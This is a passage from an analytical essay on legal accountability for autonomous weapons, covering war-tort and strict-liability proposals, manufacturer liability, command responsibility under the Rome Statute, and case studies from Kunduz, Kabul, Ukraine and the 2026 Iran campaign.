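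One reason for strict liability is that victims could hardly ever prove who was careless in designing or using an autonomous weapon. Another is that a negligence rule gives a careful army no financial reason to use the weapon less. Suppose a carefully run weapon wrongly kills one civilian in every 1,000 missions, and compensation is set at $500,000 per death. The state would owe nothing under a negligence rule, but strict liability would add $500 on average to the cost of each mission, giving the state a reason to skip missions worth less than that.

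Payments of $500 can help a family, but they are very small compared with the price of a missile and are unlikely to change how an army fights. Crootof cites a report that the United States paid about $32 million to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and spring 2007, when its defence budget was hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

The name "war tort" might matter more than the money. In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system could operate autonomously, but the crew authorised the shot. The United States soon offered compensation, and in 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to settle Iran's case at the International Court of Justice. It never admitted fault or publicly punished anyone. Crootof suspects that governments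 mind blame more than paying, and would more readily admit to a wrong that did not imply guilt. This is plausible, but being able to admit to a tort would also make it easier for a government to avoid admitting to a crime.

The 2016 proposal still requires a violation, and Mauri's argument suggests that an honest mistake often isn't one. Crootof's later article with the same main title, *War Torts* (2022), removes this requirement, so states would pay for civilian harm from lawful acts as well as unlawful ones. One objection is that a country defending itself against invasion would owe money for lawful shelling too. The best reply is that someone always bears the losses from such harm, and at present it is usually the injured civilians, who are least able to bear them.

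### "Killer pays"

Mauri proposes a narrower remedy, named after the polluter-pays principle in environmental law. The remedy is modeled on a 1972 treaty on damage from space objects. Under the treaty, a state that launches a rocket must pay for damage on the ground even if it did nothing wrong, but it must pay for damage to another country's satellite only if it was at fault. The distinction makes sense because both countries chose to take part in a dangerous activity, while the people on the ground did not.

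A treaty on autonomous weapons would similarly have two rules. Ordinary responsibility would apply to violations the state should have foreseen, and the treaty would set strict standards for testing. For false positives, the state would pay even if it was not at fault. Victims might apply directly to a claims commission, which they cannot do under the space treaty. A state could not skip the testing and budget for the payments, because poor testing would itself put it at fault.

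The space treaty's record is not encouraging. After a Soviet satellite came down in Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid half of what Canada claimed, without expressly accepting liability. Mauri admits that the first states to use autonomous weapons may well refuse to sign a similar treaty.

### What the law can ask of makers

In many countries, people can claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving negligence. A revised European Union directive, which counts software as a product, is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

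In the United States, military suppliers have more protection from liability. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine co-pilot who drowned in a crashed helicopter because its escape hatch opened outwards, against the water. The Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers known to the supplier but not to the government.

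Software that learns does not fit this test well, because a government can hardly specify how a neural network should judge open ground under fire, whereas it can specify which way a helicopter's hatch opens. The maker of the battle manager might therefore have a weaker defence than the maker of the helicopter, unless a court decided that the government's approval of the test results was enough.

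Civilians who sue have much less chance of success. Relatives of people who died on Flight 655 sued both the United States and the companies that built Aegis. In 1992 a federal appeals court rejected both claims, reasoning that combatants owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they direct force against. In an article from the Future of Life Institute, the philosopher Peter Asaro says, "You don't really have liability in war," though he notes that the American military could sue a supplier over a bad product.

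Developers rarely face criminal liability either. A war crime must be linked to an armed conflict, and Gaeta observes that programmers usually work in peacetime, before anyone knows which war their software will be used in. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful, might offer a way to hold them responsible. If that duty also bound the individuals who develop and buy weapons, a serious failure to check could make them criminally responsible. Gaeta says legal scholars have yet to explore this idea.

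Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, wants a treaty to make companies liable, and criticises the experts' draft that goes before diplomats in November 2026 for giving companies no responsibility. Such a treaty would have to specify which companies it covers. The Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip, and it would be odd to hold the chipmaker responsible in the same way as the people who trained the drone's software to recognise its targets. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) suggests dividing responsibility among programmers, manufacturers and commanders according to the risks each takes on, which would at least allow for this difference.

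AI developers have said more about how armed forces may use their models than about who should be liable when the models fail. In February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons. In its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, Anthropic refused to let its models run fully autonomous weapons, arguing that the models were not yet reliable enough. OpenAI agreed to terms that bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control.

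A company that publicly calls its model too unreliable for a task has given the kind of warning that *Boyle* requires. If an army used the model for that task anyway, the warning could help the company in court and count against the army.

### Telling a legislature within 72 hours

Lawsuits usually begin after someone has died. In October 2026, Malik and colleagues proposed an earlier check for offensive cyber operations in which software can act without a human approving each attack and might affect civilian infrastructure. Within 72 hours of authorising such a system, the government would have to notify a legislative committee with access to secrets.

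The notice would confirm that the government had internally identified the responsible unit and commander and had assessed whether the expected civilian harm was proportionate. It would also describe the range of targets and the foreseeable side effects, but omit the classified evidence. The committee could then publish a redacted finding.

A ministry can easily write a reassuring letter, so the committee could also privately question the technical staff behind the review. Malik and colleagues argue that a false account is harder to sustain under repeated questioning, though they know of no direct test of this among committees that handle secrets.

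They compared oversight bodies in six democracies and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today.

| Country | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| Australia | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or proposed |
| France | The law excludes current operations and the instructions for them |
| Germany | The committee oversees the intelligence services, not the armed forces' cyber units |
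| India | The committee has no legal right to classified briefings |
| United Kingdom | The committee and the prime minister must agree that the operation is not ongoing |
| United States | The intelligence committees could receive notices of covert action, but not of operations under military authority |

The researchers made these ratings themselves. Three separate runs of a language model on the same laws also rated only the American committees as clearly able to receive the notice. That is some evidence that the ratings are consistent, but a specialist in German or French law might still disagree.

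Reporting quickly is possible. The Pentagon must notify Congress within 48 hours of a sensitive military operation, such as a raid to capture a particular person, but need only brief Congress on offensive cyber operations once a quarter. Canadian law offers a compromise on secrecy. A minister can block the review of a current operation if the review would be harmful, but must give reasons, and the block ends when the operation does.

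Malik and colleagues recognise that a government could avoid the duty by never completing the internal review that triggers it, so they would make the authorisation itself the trigger. Their exclusion of defensive tools seems harder to justify, because such tools can also kill civilians.

### Whether payment is enough

Payment cannot fully replace punishment, which Human Rights Watch (2015) argues deters future crimes and gives victims the satisfaction of knowing that a guilty party was condemned. Victims who are paid without an admission don't get that condemnation, and because the money comes from taxpayers, the officials who chose the weapon may lose nothing.

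Victims may not receive any payment. Only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice, and only against states that have accepted its authority. In 2016, Crootof found that 72 of the 193 UN members had accepted it in general, and that China, France, Russia and the United States had not. Victims usually cannot sue in foreign courts either, because states are immune there for what their armies do. Even if a case goes ahead, the system's design and training data may be classified, according to the Lieber Institute article. Crootof suggests a special tribunal where independent representatives could sue on behalf of victims, but states would have to agree to create it.

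Defenders of the view can reply that punishing individuals does little better. War crimes generally require intent or recklessness, so there may be nobody to convict. The United States publicly punished nobody for Flight 655, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody for the Kabul strike. Families who wait for a conviction may get neither a verdict nor money. Crootof also opposes extending war crimes to cover negligence, because this could undermine a system of criminal law that took nearly seventy years to build.

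The reply is convincing where nobody is guilty, but it doesn't justify paying instead of prosecuting when somebody is. Crootof and Mauri both keep criminal law for people who act deliberately. A settlement could also end the search for facts, as Iran's case ended before the court could rule on who was at fault. Any payment scheme should therefore require the state to publish what happened, even after the families accept the money.

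### Who pays and who explains at the bridge

In the crossing, the state killed no enemy and no civilian, so the soldiers' families would get nothing under war torts. But armed forces commonly pay death benefits regardless of fault, which is close to what Crootof wants for civilians. American soldiers and their families generally cannot sue the government over deaths in service, but in 2013 the UK Supreme Court allowed families of soldiers killed in Iraq to pursue claims about equipment and training decisions made away from the battlefield. A British family might therefore be able to challenge how the ministry tested the battle manager.

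The maker's liability would depend partly on whether it knew that the system misjudged open ground and failed to disclose this. The army should explain to the families why it trusted the system, but it would probably need the maker's engineers to explain why the estimate was 4%. The army should therefore have used the purchase contract to require the maker to provide such explanations.

In version B, the strike is the state's act even though no person chose it. Whether the state must pay the families of the two civilians depends on which rule applies.

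| Rule | Would the state pay for the two civilians? |
|---|---|
| Existing state responsibility | Only if the strike was unlawful |
| Crootof's 2016 proposal | Only if the strike was a serious violation |
| Mauri's proposal | Probably only if the strike was unlawful |
| Crootof's 2022 proposal | Yes, even if the strike was lawful |

Mauri's no-fault rule probably doesn't help, because the system made no error and the strike was therefore not a false positive. The strike would be unlawful if the expected harm to civilians was excessive compared with the military advantage. A court would have to decide that, if the families can find one to hear the case.

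The defence minister should explain the strike to the legislature, using facts from the commander and the company. If the 72-hour rule had also covered systems like the battle manager, a notice would have had to describe the foreseeable harm to civilians, and whoever drafted it would have had a good chance of noticing that the commander's cap did not mention civilians.

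## Can a commander be convicted or disciplined for what a system did?

In December 1945 an American military commission in Manila sentenced General Tomoyuki Yamashita to death because troops under his command had murdered tens of thousands of civilians in the Philippines. Prosecutors charged him only with failing to control his men, not with ordering the killings or knowing about them. Yamashita replied that American attacks had broken his communications. The US Supreme Court let the verdict stand, and the army hanged him in February 1946. Justice Frank Murphy had dissented, objecting that the United States had wrecked Yamashita's ability to command and then condemned him for losing control.

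If courts still applied that standard, the commander at the bridge would have reason to worry, because jamming cut that link too. Later courts have required prosecutors to prove much more about what a commander knew. They have not yet applied the law to machines. In May 2025, Marta Bo wrote in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that nobody had yet stood trial for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon system (AWS) or other AI targeting system. The answer therefore has to come from treaties and cases about human subordinates. A prosecutor could charge the commander with a war crime of their own, or with failing to stop or punish a subordinate's crime.

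### Charging the commander with the strike

Two of the war crimes in Article 8 of the Rome Statute might cover version B, in which the system's strike killed two civilians. One is intentionally directing an attack against civilians who are not taking part in the fighting. The other, disproportionate attack, is intentionally launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The treaty includes the second crime only for wars between states, so we assume that the bridge is in one.

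A charge of attacking civilians would probably fail at once, because nothing in the case suggests that the system aimed at them. Judges have sometimes inferred such an aim from the choice of weapon. Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, ordered rocket attacks on Zagreb in 1995. The rockets were too inaccurate to hit a specific target in a city, so the court treated the attacks as aimed at civilians. A commander who sent a system into a town when it could not tell civilians from soldiers might face the same inference. That inference is less likely here, because the battle manager correctly estimated the danger to the two civilians.

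Disproportionate attack is the more promising charge. The prosecutor would first have to show that the commander launched the strike. Bo, citing Gaeta, notes that it is unclear whether an attack caused by a system's failure counts as the user's act. This is easier to show in Version B, because the commander switched on a system that could launch strikes and it launched one without failing.

The harm must also be clearly excessive. A court would compare the system's estimate of 0.6 expected civilian deaths with the value of holding the bridge. An important bridge might justify that risk, and doubtful cases go unpunished because the excess must be clear. A better argument against the strike is that the crossing endangered no civilians and, by the system's estimate, carried only 0.16 expected deaths among soldiers. Choosing the strike may well have broken the duty to take precautions, which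 could make the state responsible, but Article 8 does not make such a failure a crime in itself.

The charge would most likely fail for lack of knowledge. Article 30 of the statute requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events, and the court's judges have read those words as requiring virtual certainty. The commander did not know about the strike. The 30% figure existed only in the system, and a computer's estimate does not count in criminal law as the knowledge of an officer who never saw it.

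A human officer who had read the estimate and personally ordered the strike might well escape conviction too. On a strict reading of Article 30, the officer would lack the required knowledge, because deaths with a 30% chance of happening are not virtually certain.

Other courts have accepted recklessness. Kevin Jon Heller (2023), a law professor who advises the International Criminal Court's prosecutor on war crimes, notes that it is sometimes enough under customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow as law. Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan write in *“Mistakes” in War* (2024) that several international courts have found criminal intent in recklessness, and they conclude that a "mistake" can be a war crime under existing law.

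Tihomir Blaškić was a Bosnian Croat officer whose troops killed Muslim civilians in central Bosnia in 1993. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia sentenced him to 45 years in prison. A central issue in his case was how much risk a commander must have foreseen. The trial judges held that he was guilty of ordering crimes if he knew of a risk that his men would commit them and accepted that risk. In 2004 the appeals judges rejected this standard. They reasoned that violations are always possible in war, so the standard would make every commander who issues an order a criminal. They required that a commander be aware of a "substantial likelihood" that someone would commit a crime in carrying out the order.

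The judges also compared national laws. The US Model Penal Code, for example, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The table applies each standard to an officer who knew a strike had a 30% chance of killing two civilians, assuming the strike was not worth that risk.

| Standard | What the officer must have known | Is a known 30% risk enough? |
|---|---|---|
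| Article 30 of the Rome Statute | The deaths were virtually certain | Probably not |
| ICTY, for ordering a crime | A crime was substantially likely | Arguable |
| Recklessness in the Model Penal Code | There was a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Probably |
| Negligence | Nothing, if a careful officer would have known | Yes |

The commander in version B left civilians out of the cap, and a charge of recklessness would depend on why. If they realised that the system might strike near civilians and left it free to do so, they consciously took the risk. If the thought never occurred to them, they were at most negligent, which is not enough for these crimes. Crootof similarly concludes that someone who deploys an autonomous weapon is liable only if they intended civilian harm, or foresaw that it was reasonably likely and used the weapon anyway. Oddly, this makes an officer who writes a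 memo about the danger to civilians easier to convict than one who never considers it. An officer who sees the danger is best protected by also setting a limit on the system after writing the memo.

Heller argues that involving many people can make a conviction easier, since only one of them needs the guilty knowledge. In his example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know it could make this mistake, but the programmer did. Heller thinks the programmer could be guilty of aiding and abetting.

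Charging the programmer with aiding the killings is difficult because the Blaškić judgment defines aiding as knowingly assisting someone else's crime, and here neither the officer nor the machine committed one. Article 25 of the Rome Statute offers a better basis because it covers a person who commits a crime through someone else, even if that other person is innocent. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the programmer knew such killings would happen in the ordinary course of events, not merely that they could.

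### The time between the order and the attack

Criminal law normally requires the guilty act and the guilty state of mind to occur at the same time. The commander acted when they switched the system on, but the strike may have come hours later. Malik and colleagues call this gap temporal displacement, and warn that it lets a commander deny knowing what the system went on to do.

Delay alone is no defence. Someone who plants a time bomb on Monday is guilty of murder if it kills on Thursday as planned, even if the bomber is asleep by then. But the bomber knows on Monday what will explode and where. When the commander activated the battle manager, neither a person nor the system had chosen a target, so nobody could weigh the likely harm to civilians against the value of hitting it.

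The law already handles short gaps between firing a weapon and its impact. In one of Heller's examples, a soldier fires a guided missile at an ammunition depot, believing that only a few civilians are there, and dozens more arrive while the missile is in the air. The soldier is not guilty, because guilt depends on what they believed when they fired. With an autonomous system, the gap may last as long as the mission, and much more can change in that time.

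A prosecutor might reply by describing the commander's act more broadly. Suppose the commander expected the system to launch ten strikes, each with a 30% chance of killing civilians. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one kills civilians is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, which is close to virtual certainty. But the commander could know that some strike will kill civilians without knowing that any particular strike will cause excessive harm. It is unclear whether a commander who authorises the whole series has launched one attack or ten.

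The prosecutor must also link the commander's act to the deaths. When something intervenes between an act and a harm, courts often ask whether it was foreseeable. Bo warns that foreseeability may be impossible to establish for a system whose workings nobody can reconstruct. It is easier to establish in Version B, because a strike was an obvious choice for a system that had strikes available, even if the timing was not obvious.

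Bo expects cases to depend increasingly on failures to act, because people will mostly supervise machines instead of directing each attack. An officer who watches a system pick an unlawful target and does nothing has the guilty state of mind at the time the law requires it. Jamming rules out such a charge at the bridge, unless the commander saw a warning before the link failed and left the system running.

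### Charging the commander with a subordinate's crime

Command responsibility was the basis of the case against Yamashita, and Article 28 of the Rome Statute contains its modern form. A military commander is liable for crimes by forces under their effective command and control if the crimes result from the commander's failure to control those forces properly. The commander must have known, or should have known, that the forces were committing the crimes or about to commit them, and must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, punish them or report them for prosecution.

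| Element of Article 28 | A platoon murders two civilians | The battle manager kills two civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Forces under effective control | Yes, if the platoon normally obeys | Doubtful, because "forces" seems to mean people and the link was down |
| A crime by those forces | Yes, murder | No, because a program cannot form criminal intent |
| The commander knew or should have known | Depends on the warnings | No crime to know about, though the danger was foreseeable |
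| Failure to prevent, punish or report | Depends on what the commander did | Limits were possible beforehand, but punishment is not |
| Crimes resulted from poor control | Depends on the evidence | The strike may have, but it was not a crime by the system |

A charge of superior responsibility fails if no subordinate committed a crime. The trial judgment against the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, which Case Matrix Network reproduces, ties a superior's liability to "a crime for which his subordinate is criminally responsible", and a program is not criminally responsible for anything. Heller reports that nearly all scholars, including supporters of autonomous weapons, accept that the doctrine does not apply to machine subordinates. A small minority think that an autonomous weapon can have a guilty mind.

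As a result, commanders who ignore warnings gain the most. Suppose a commander ignored ten reports that the battle manager had launched unlawful strikes. If the reports had been about a platoon, Article 28 would apply to its next murder, but because they are about software, the prosecutor has to fall back on direct liability and prove that the commander knew enough to be guilty of the strike itself. Ten warnings may make that possible. Heller observes that an operator who kept using a weapon they knew had behaved unpredictably could hardly plead ignorance.

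Even when subordinates are human, a commander's carelessness is not always enough to convict them. Under the ICTY's statute, superiors were liable if they "had reason to know" of crimes. Blaškić's trial judges thought that ignorance was no defence if it came from neglecting a commander's duties. The appeals judges disagreed, ruling that a superior is liable only if available information would have put them on notice of crimes, and that failing to gather information is not an offence by itself. They also endorsed an earlier ruling by the tribunal for Rwanda that rejected criminal negligence as a basis for command responsibility. They acquitted Blaškić of many charges and cut his sentence to nine years, as the International Crimes Database records.

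The information needed to put a commander on notice need not be specific. In the case of Ignace Bagilishema, a Rwandan mayor, it was enough for a superior to have "some general information" about possible unlawful acts by subordinates, according to *Had reason to know standard*, published by the IRMCT, the court that took over the work of both tribunals. If machines counted as subordinates, a test report showing that a system sometimes strikes civilians unlawfully might put a commander on notice. The rule would then reward commanders for not asking for such reports.

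Article 28 is stricter for commanders because its "should have known" standard covers some who had no such information. In 2009, judges of the International Criminal Court read the phrase as a form of negligence. Malik and colleagues therefore think a prosecutor there could still argue from a system's documented abilities, but could not cite Blaškić as authority. They quote the appeals judges in that case, who said that knowing of "any kind of risk, however low" is not enough. That statement concerned ordering crimes, not command responsibility, but the judges' ruling on "reason to know" leads to the same conclusion. Malik and colleagues add that a system acting at machine speed may give no warning before the harm occurs.

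The duty to prevent crimes also has limits. In 2018 the court's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese leader whose militia had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic, partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties of commanding troops from another country. A commander cut off from a system by jamming can do even less during the battle. Any failure would have to be in how the commander prepared, such as sending the system out without instructions for what to do if the link failed.

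Command responsibility still applies between people. If a soldier deliberately uses an autonomous weapon to kill prisoners, the soldier is a murderer, and an officer who learns of it and does nothing is liable in the ordinary way. In the bridge case, if the commander's recklessness made the strike a crime, a general above the commander who knew of that recklessness and allowed it could also be liable under Article 28.

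States could rewrite the article to cover machines, but most amendments to the Rome Statute take effect only after seven-eighths of the member states ratify them. A national parliament could more easily create a separate offence of recklessly deploying an autonomous weapon. Courts could apply that offence without treating the machine as if it had committed a crime.

### Soldiers who die under their own command

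The order to cross was not a war crime, because enemy troops may lawfully shoot at soldiers in battle and the law of armed conflict does not forbid commanders from sending their own soldiers into danger. The law does give soldiers some protection from their own side. In the case of the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda, judges of the International Criminal Court held in 2017 that raping child soldiers in one's own armed group could be a war crime. But an order to cross open ground under fire is an ordinary part of fighting.

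Military law covers careless commanders instead. American service members can be court-martialled for negligent dereliction of duty or negligent homicide, and British and Australian law both make it an offence to perform a military duty negligently. A prosecutor must prove that the commander was less careful than a reasonable officer would have been, but doesn't have to prove that the commander foresaw the deaths. The same offences apply in version B, where an officer who carelessly left civilians out of the cap could be guilty of neglecting a duty even without having committed a war crime.

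Commander Alfredo Sanchez pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty in 2018 after his destroyer, the USS *John S. McCain*, collided with a tanker and ten sailors died. The crew had lost track of which console controlled the steering. Investigators criticised the navy's training and the design of the touchscreen controls, but this did not relieve Sanchez of his own duties. Likewise, a defect in the battle manager would not excuse a commander who had skipped the checks meant to find it.

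Charges of this kind can also be unfair. In July 1945 a Japanese submarine sank the cruiser USS *Indianapolis*, and about 880 of the 1,195 men on board died. A court martial convicted Captain Charles McVay of endangering the ship by failing to steer a zigzag course. His orders had left the choice to him, the submarine's commander testified that zigzagging would have made no difference, and the navy had not told him what it knew about submarines on his route. Congress passed a resolution in 2000 stating that McVay should be cleared.

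The commander at the bridge could be in McVay's position if the army or the maker knew that the system underestimated the danger of open ground and kept this quiet. The commander would be closer to Sanchez's position if the test results were in a file they never opened. It would also count against them that the 5% cap did not require the system to be confident in its estimate. But the armed forces decide whether to bring charges, and the senior officers involved may include people who approved the system. Those people have a reason to blame the commander, but also a reason to avoid a trial that would examine the purchase.

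### Whether human error is a fair comparison

Human Rights Watch predicted in 2015 that operators, commanders and programmers would probably escape liability for what fully autonomous weapons do. Heller accepts that some killings will go unpunished, but denies that this is a reason to ban the weapons. He argues that an accountability gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the gap when human soldiers fight.

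That existing gap is large. A bombardier is not guilty if an unexpected wind carries bombs from a military base into a civilian area. The same is true of a drone operator who kills mourners at a funeral in the honest belief that they are Taliban fighters, and of a soldier who shoots a small child after mistaking a stuffed toy for a grenade. Heller adds that an honest mistake rules out intent, knowledge and recklessness, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. Machines will also make errors that no one can be punished for, but he cares about whether they make them more often than people do.

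"More often" could refer to each strike or to the whole war. Suppose human crews wrongly kill civilians in 2 strikes out of 100, and a machine does so in 1 out of 100. If machines make strikes so cheap that the army launches 1,000 instead of 100, civilians are wrongly killed in 10 strikes instead of 2. That is half the rate per strike but five times as many fatal errors over the war. Heller could reply that the extra strikes are the real problem, but an army may be able to launch them only because it has the machine.

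Bo mainly objects that errors can no longer be clearly attributed to either a human or a machine. People choose the training data and target categories, and the software then influences what other people see and decide. An officer may make the final mistake after earlier failures in the system have made it almost inevitable, which she calls a forced error. In some aviation accidents, pilots were blamed even though automated systems had gradually taken over control. Counting such accidents as human error gives Heller the wrong baseline.

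Bo also doubts that the human baseline exists, because armies publish few figures on their own targeting errors. Hathaway and Khan offer a partial baseline. They examined the US military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties and found that errors were far more common than officials generally acknowledged. This supports Heller, because it shows a worse human record, but it also supports Bo's doubt about official figures.

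Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that psychologists have studied human decisions under stress and that armies have extensive data on shooting accuracy. He argues that a state that wants to use the weapon must prove that the weapon will comply with the law at least as well as soldiers in that kind of fighting. He agrees with Bo that teams of people and machines need study. Heller defends the comparison well but does not return to the people who go unpunished.

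Heller is right that a ban needs more than proof that machines would leave some deaths unpunished, but Bo is more persuasive about what should follow. The existing gap results partly from choices, including a focus on intended harm and a lack of political will to pursue other cases, and states can make different choices about both humans and machines. If a country punished recklessness in every deadly strike, Heller's comparison would have a different baseline.

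### Kunduz and Kabul

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 staff and patients. The crew meant to hit a nearby building that the Taliban had seized. They had taken off early without a list of protected sites, and an electronics failure on the aircraft kept them from receiving one in flight. Their targeting system first directed them to an empty field, so they chose the nearest large building that seemed to match a verbal description. The system later pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept to their choice.

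US military investigators found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but concluded that nobody had committed a war crime, because nobody had meant to attack a hospital. The military disciplined sixteen people, with penalties including reprimands and removal from command, but put nobody on trial. Hathaway and Khan note that commentators widely criticised the finding on war crimes. If recklessness can be enough for a war crime, the lack of intent does not rule one out, and a court would have to ask what risks the crew and their commanders had consciously taken.

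On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. American forces had spent hours watching an aid worker whom they mistook for an Islamic State bomber. An Air Force inspector general found no violation of the law, and blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. Video showed a child near the target two minutes before the launch. In December 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' recommendation to punish no one.

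Afghanistan was a member of the International Criminal Court at the time of both strikes, so the court could have examined them. But in September 2021 its prosecutor deprioritized American conduct to focus on the Taliban and Islamic State.

Both cases support Heller's claim about the present law. People took part at every stage, 52 people died, and no court convicted anyone. Kunduz also fits Bo's description of linked errors, because human and machine errors both contributed to the attack. The electronics failed, and the targeting system's output was first misleading and later in conflict with the crew's own judgment. The crew didn't trust it either time.

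Discipline had very different results in the two cases. At Kunduz, investigators could name people who had failed to follow particular rules. In Kabul, they described a shared misjudgement and found no individual failure they thought deserved punishment. An autonomous system may make the Kabul result more common, because fewer people have specific duties during the attack. An army can counter this by assigning duties before the battle. At the bridge, it could have required one named officer to confirm that the system's limits covered civilians, and another to decide whether the system could launch strikes after losing contact. An officer who skipped either task could then face discipline, even if the strike was not a war crime.

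## Does a human judgement still stand behind what the system does?

Giving a named officer the job of checking a system means someone can be disciplined, but it protects nobody if the officer approves whatever appears on the screen. Apart from Sparrow's, every view of who should answer for the deaths at the bridge assumes that some person made a real decision, whether about the cap, the purchase or the launch. Recent cases from Ukraine and Iran give some idea of how far such decisions now determine what a system does. The evidence is uneven, so it helps to separate what is known about each case from what is inferred before looking for the last point at which a person decided something.

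### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told journalists that drones had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier without a human choosing the targets. According to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian report based on a New Scientist article, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes. They then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they searched an area near Bakhmut and attacked whatever their software recognised. The operators saw no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones later found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

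Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that the claim comes from Kokhanovskyy and that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Nobody filmed the attack, so the deaths are inferred from what the piloted drones showed later, on a stretch of front where other weapons could also have killed the men. A drone maker has an obvious reason to advertise, but Kokhanovskyy was also describing full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, which Ukraine's defence ministry doesn't allow in general use. Kokhanovskyy said this restriction was why the technology had not spread.

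If the account is right, the last human decision was the launch, which set the area, the time and the rule for attacking. Castellanos-Jankiewicz quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." In one way this is a bigger decision than a drone pilot usually makes, and similar to an artillery officer's decision to shell a trench, because the people launching the system chose in advance to kill everyone the software could find.

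But a pilot watching a video feed can spare a soldier who raises his hands, and Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones. Software that attacks everything it recognises cannot spare someone who surrenders, so the test gave up a protection that the usual method offered. Whoever ordered the launch would have to answer for giving it up, and for making sure no civilians were in the area.

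It is fairly clear who should answer here, but investigators would struggle to establish what happened. Small Wars Journal notes that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. Investigators might then have only the bodies, the wreckage and the word of the people who launched the drones.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The Russian drone that killed three civilians on 6 July 2026 left better evidence. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times report, describes what Ukrainian investigators found in the wreckage of that drone and others in the city. The drones had cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars, but no antennas. The module in the fatal attack was not encrypted, so the investigators could see the stored terrain pictures that kept the drone on course and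 code that showed what kinds of target it had been trained to recognise.

Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) adds that the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. It also notes that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed people. The reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. There is therefore outside confirmation for this type of drone, but the evidence for the fatal one is the word of Ukrainian officials and experts.

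The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but a drone can also fly to fixed coordinates without an antenna. The conclusion that software chose the target therefore depends on the investigators' reading of the code, and they say only that the drone was "most likely" heading for propane tanks.

The last human decision was to program the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where the software would choose an object. But the drone hit a wall on the way and exploded, so the immediate cause of the deaths was a navigation failure, which could also have happened to a drone with preset coordinates.

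Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended these deaths, since the operators chose a category of target and not a victim. Most bombing is similar, in that the attackers rarely know who will die. Air-defence officials in the city say that Russia has been aiming these drones at pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. A petrol station is normally a civilian object. If this one had no military use, the people who programmed the flight chose an unlawful target before the drone took off, and they should answer for that whatever the software did next. The drone's autonomy would matter more if they had sent it to a barracks and it had turned towards a petrol station by itself.

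### A thousand targets in a day

The US campaign against Iran in early 2026 was organised differently, because American policy required people to select every target. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports that US Central Command said its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which works out to about one every 86 seconds.

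Planners drew up the target list before the war began, so the figure does not measure how long anyone thought about each target. But planning had become much faster too. It ran through the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data sources. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders can use it to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. It can then process damage reports and produce new lists within minutes. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), drawing on officials involved in a Pentagon investigation, reports that much of the work of preparing target lists shrank from hours to several minutes.

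In the sequence Defense One describes, people still carry out the later steps. A specialist matches each target with a weapon, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners turn the results into orders. Defense One raises the concern that targets now arrive faster than people can check them.

Suppose one entry in 200 is out of date, so a list of 1,000 targets includes five wrong ones. In an hour, a reviewer can find a recent picture of a building and compare it with the file, but spending an hour on each target would take 1,000 hours, or a 40-hour week for 25 people. At five minutes each, the list would take about 83 hours, which two people could nearly manage in a week. But five minutes may be enough only to confirm that the file is complete, and an out-of-date file can pass that check.

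The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine*, on the war in Ukraine, describes safeguards that exist in name only once there are more targets than any operator can review. An army can then truthfully say that a human approved every strike, even though its operators could not have reviewed every target.

### The school in Minab

One of the first day's targets was an elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles hit it on 28 February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

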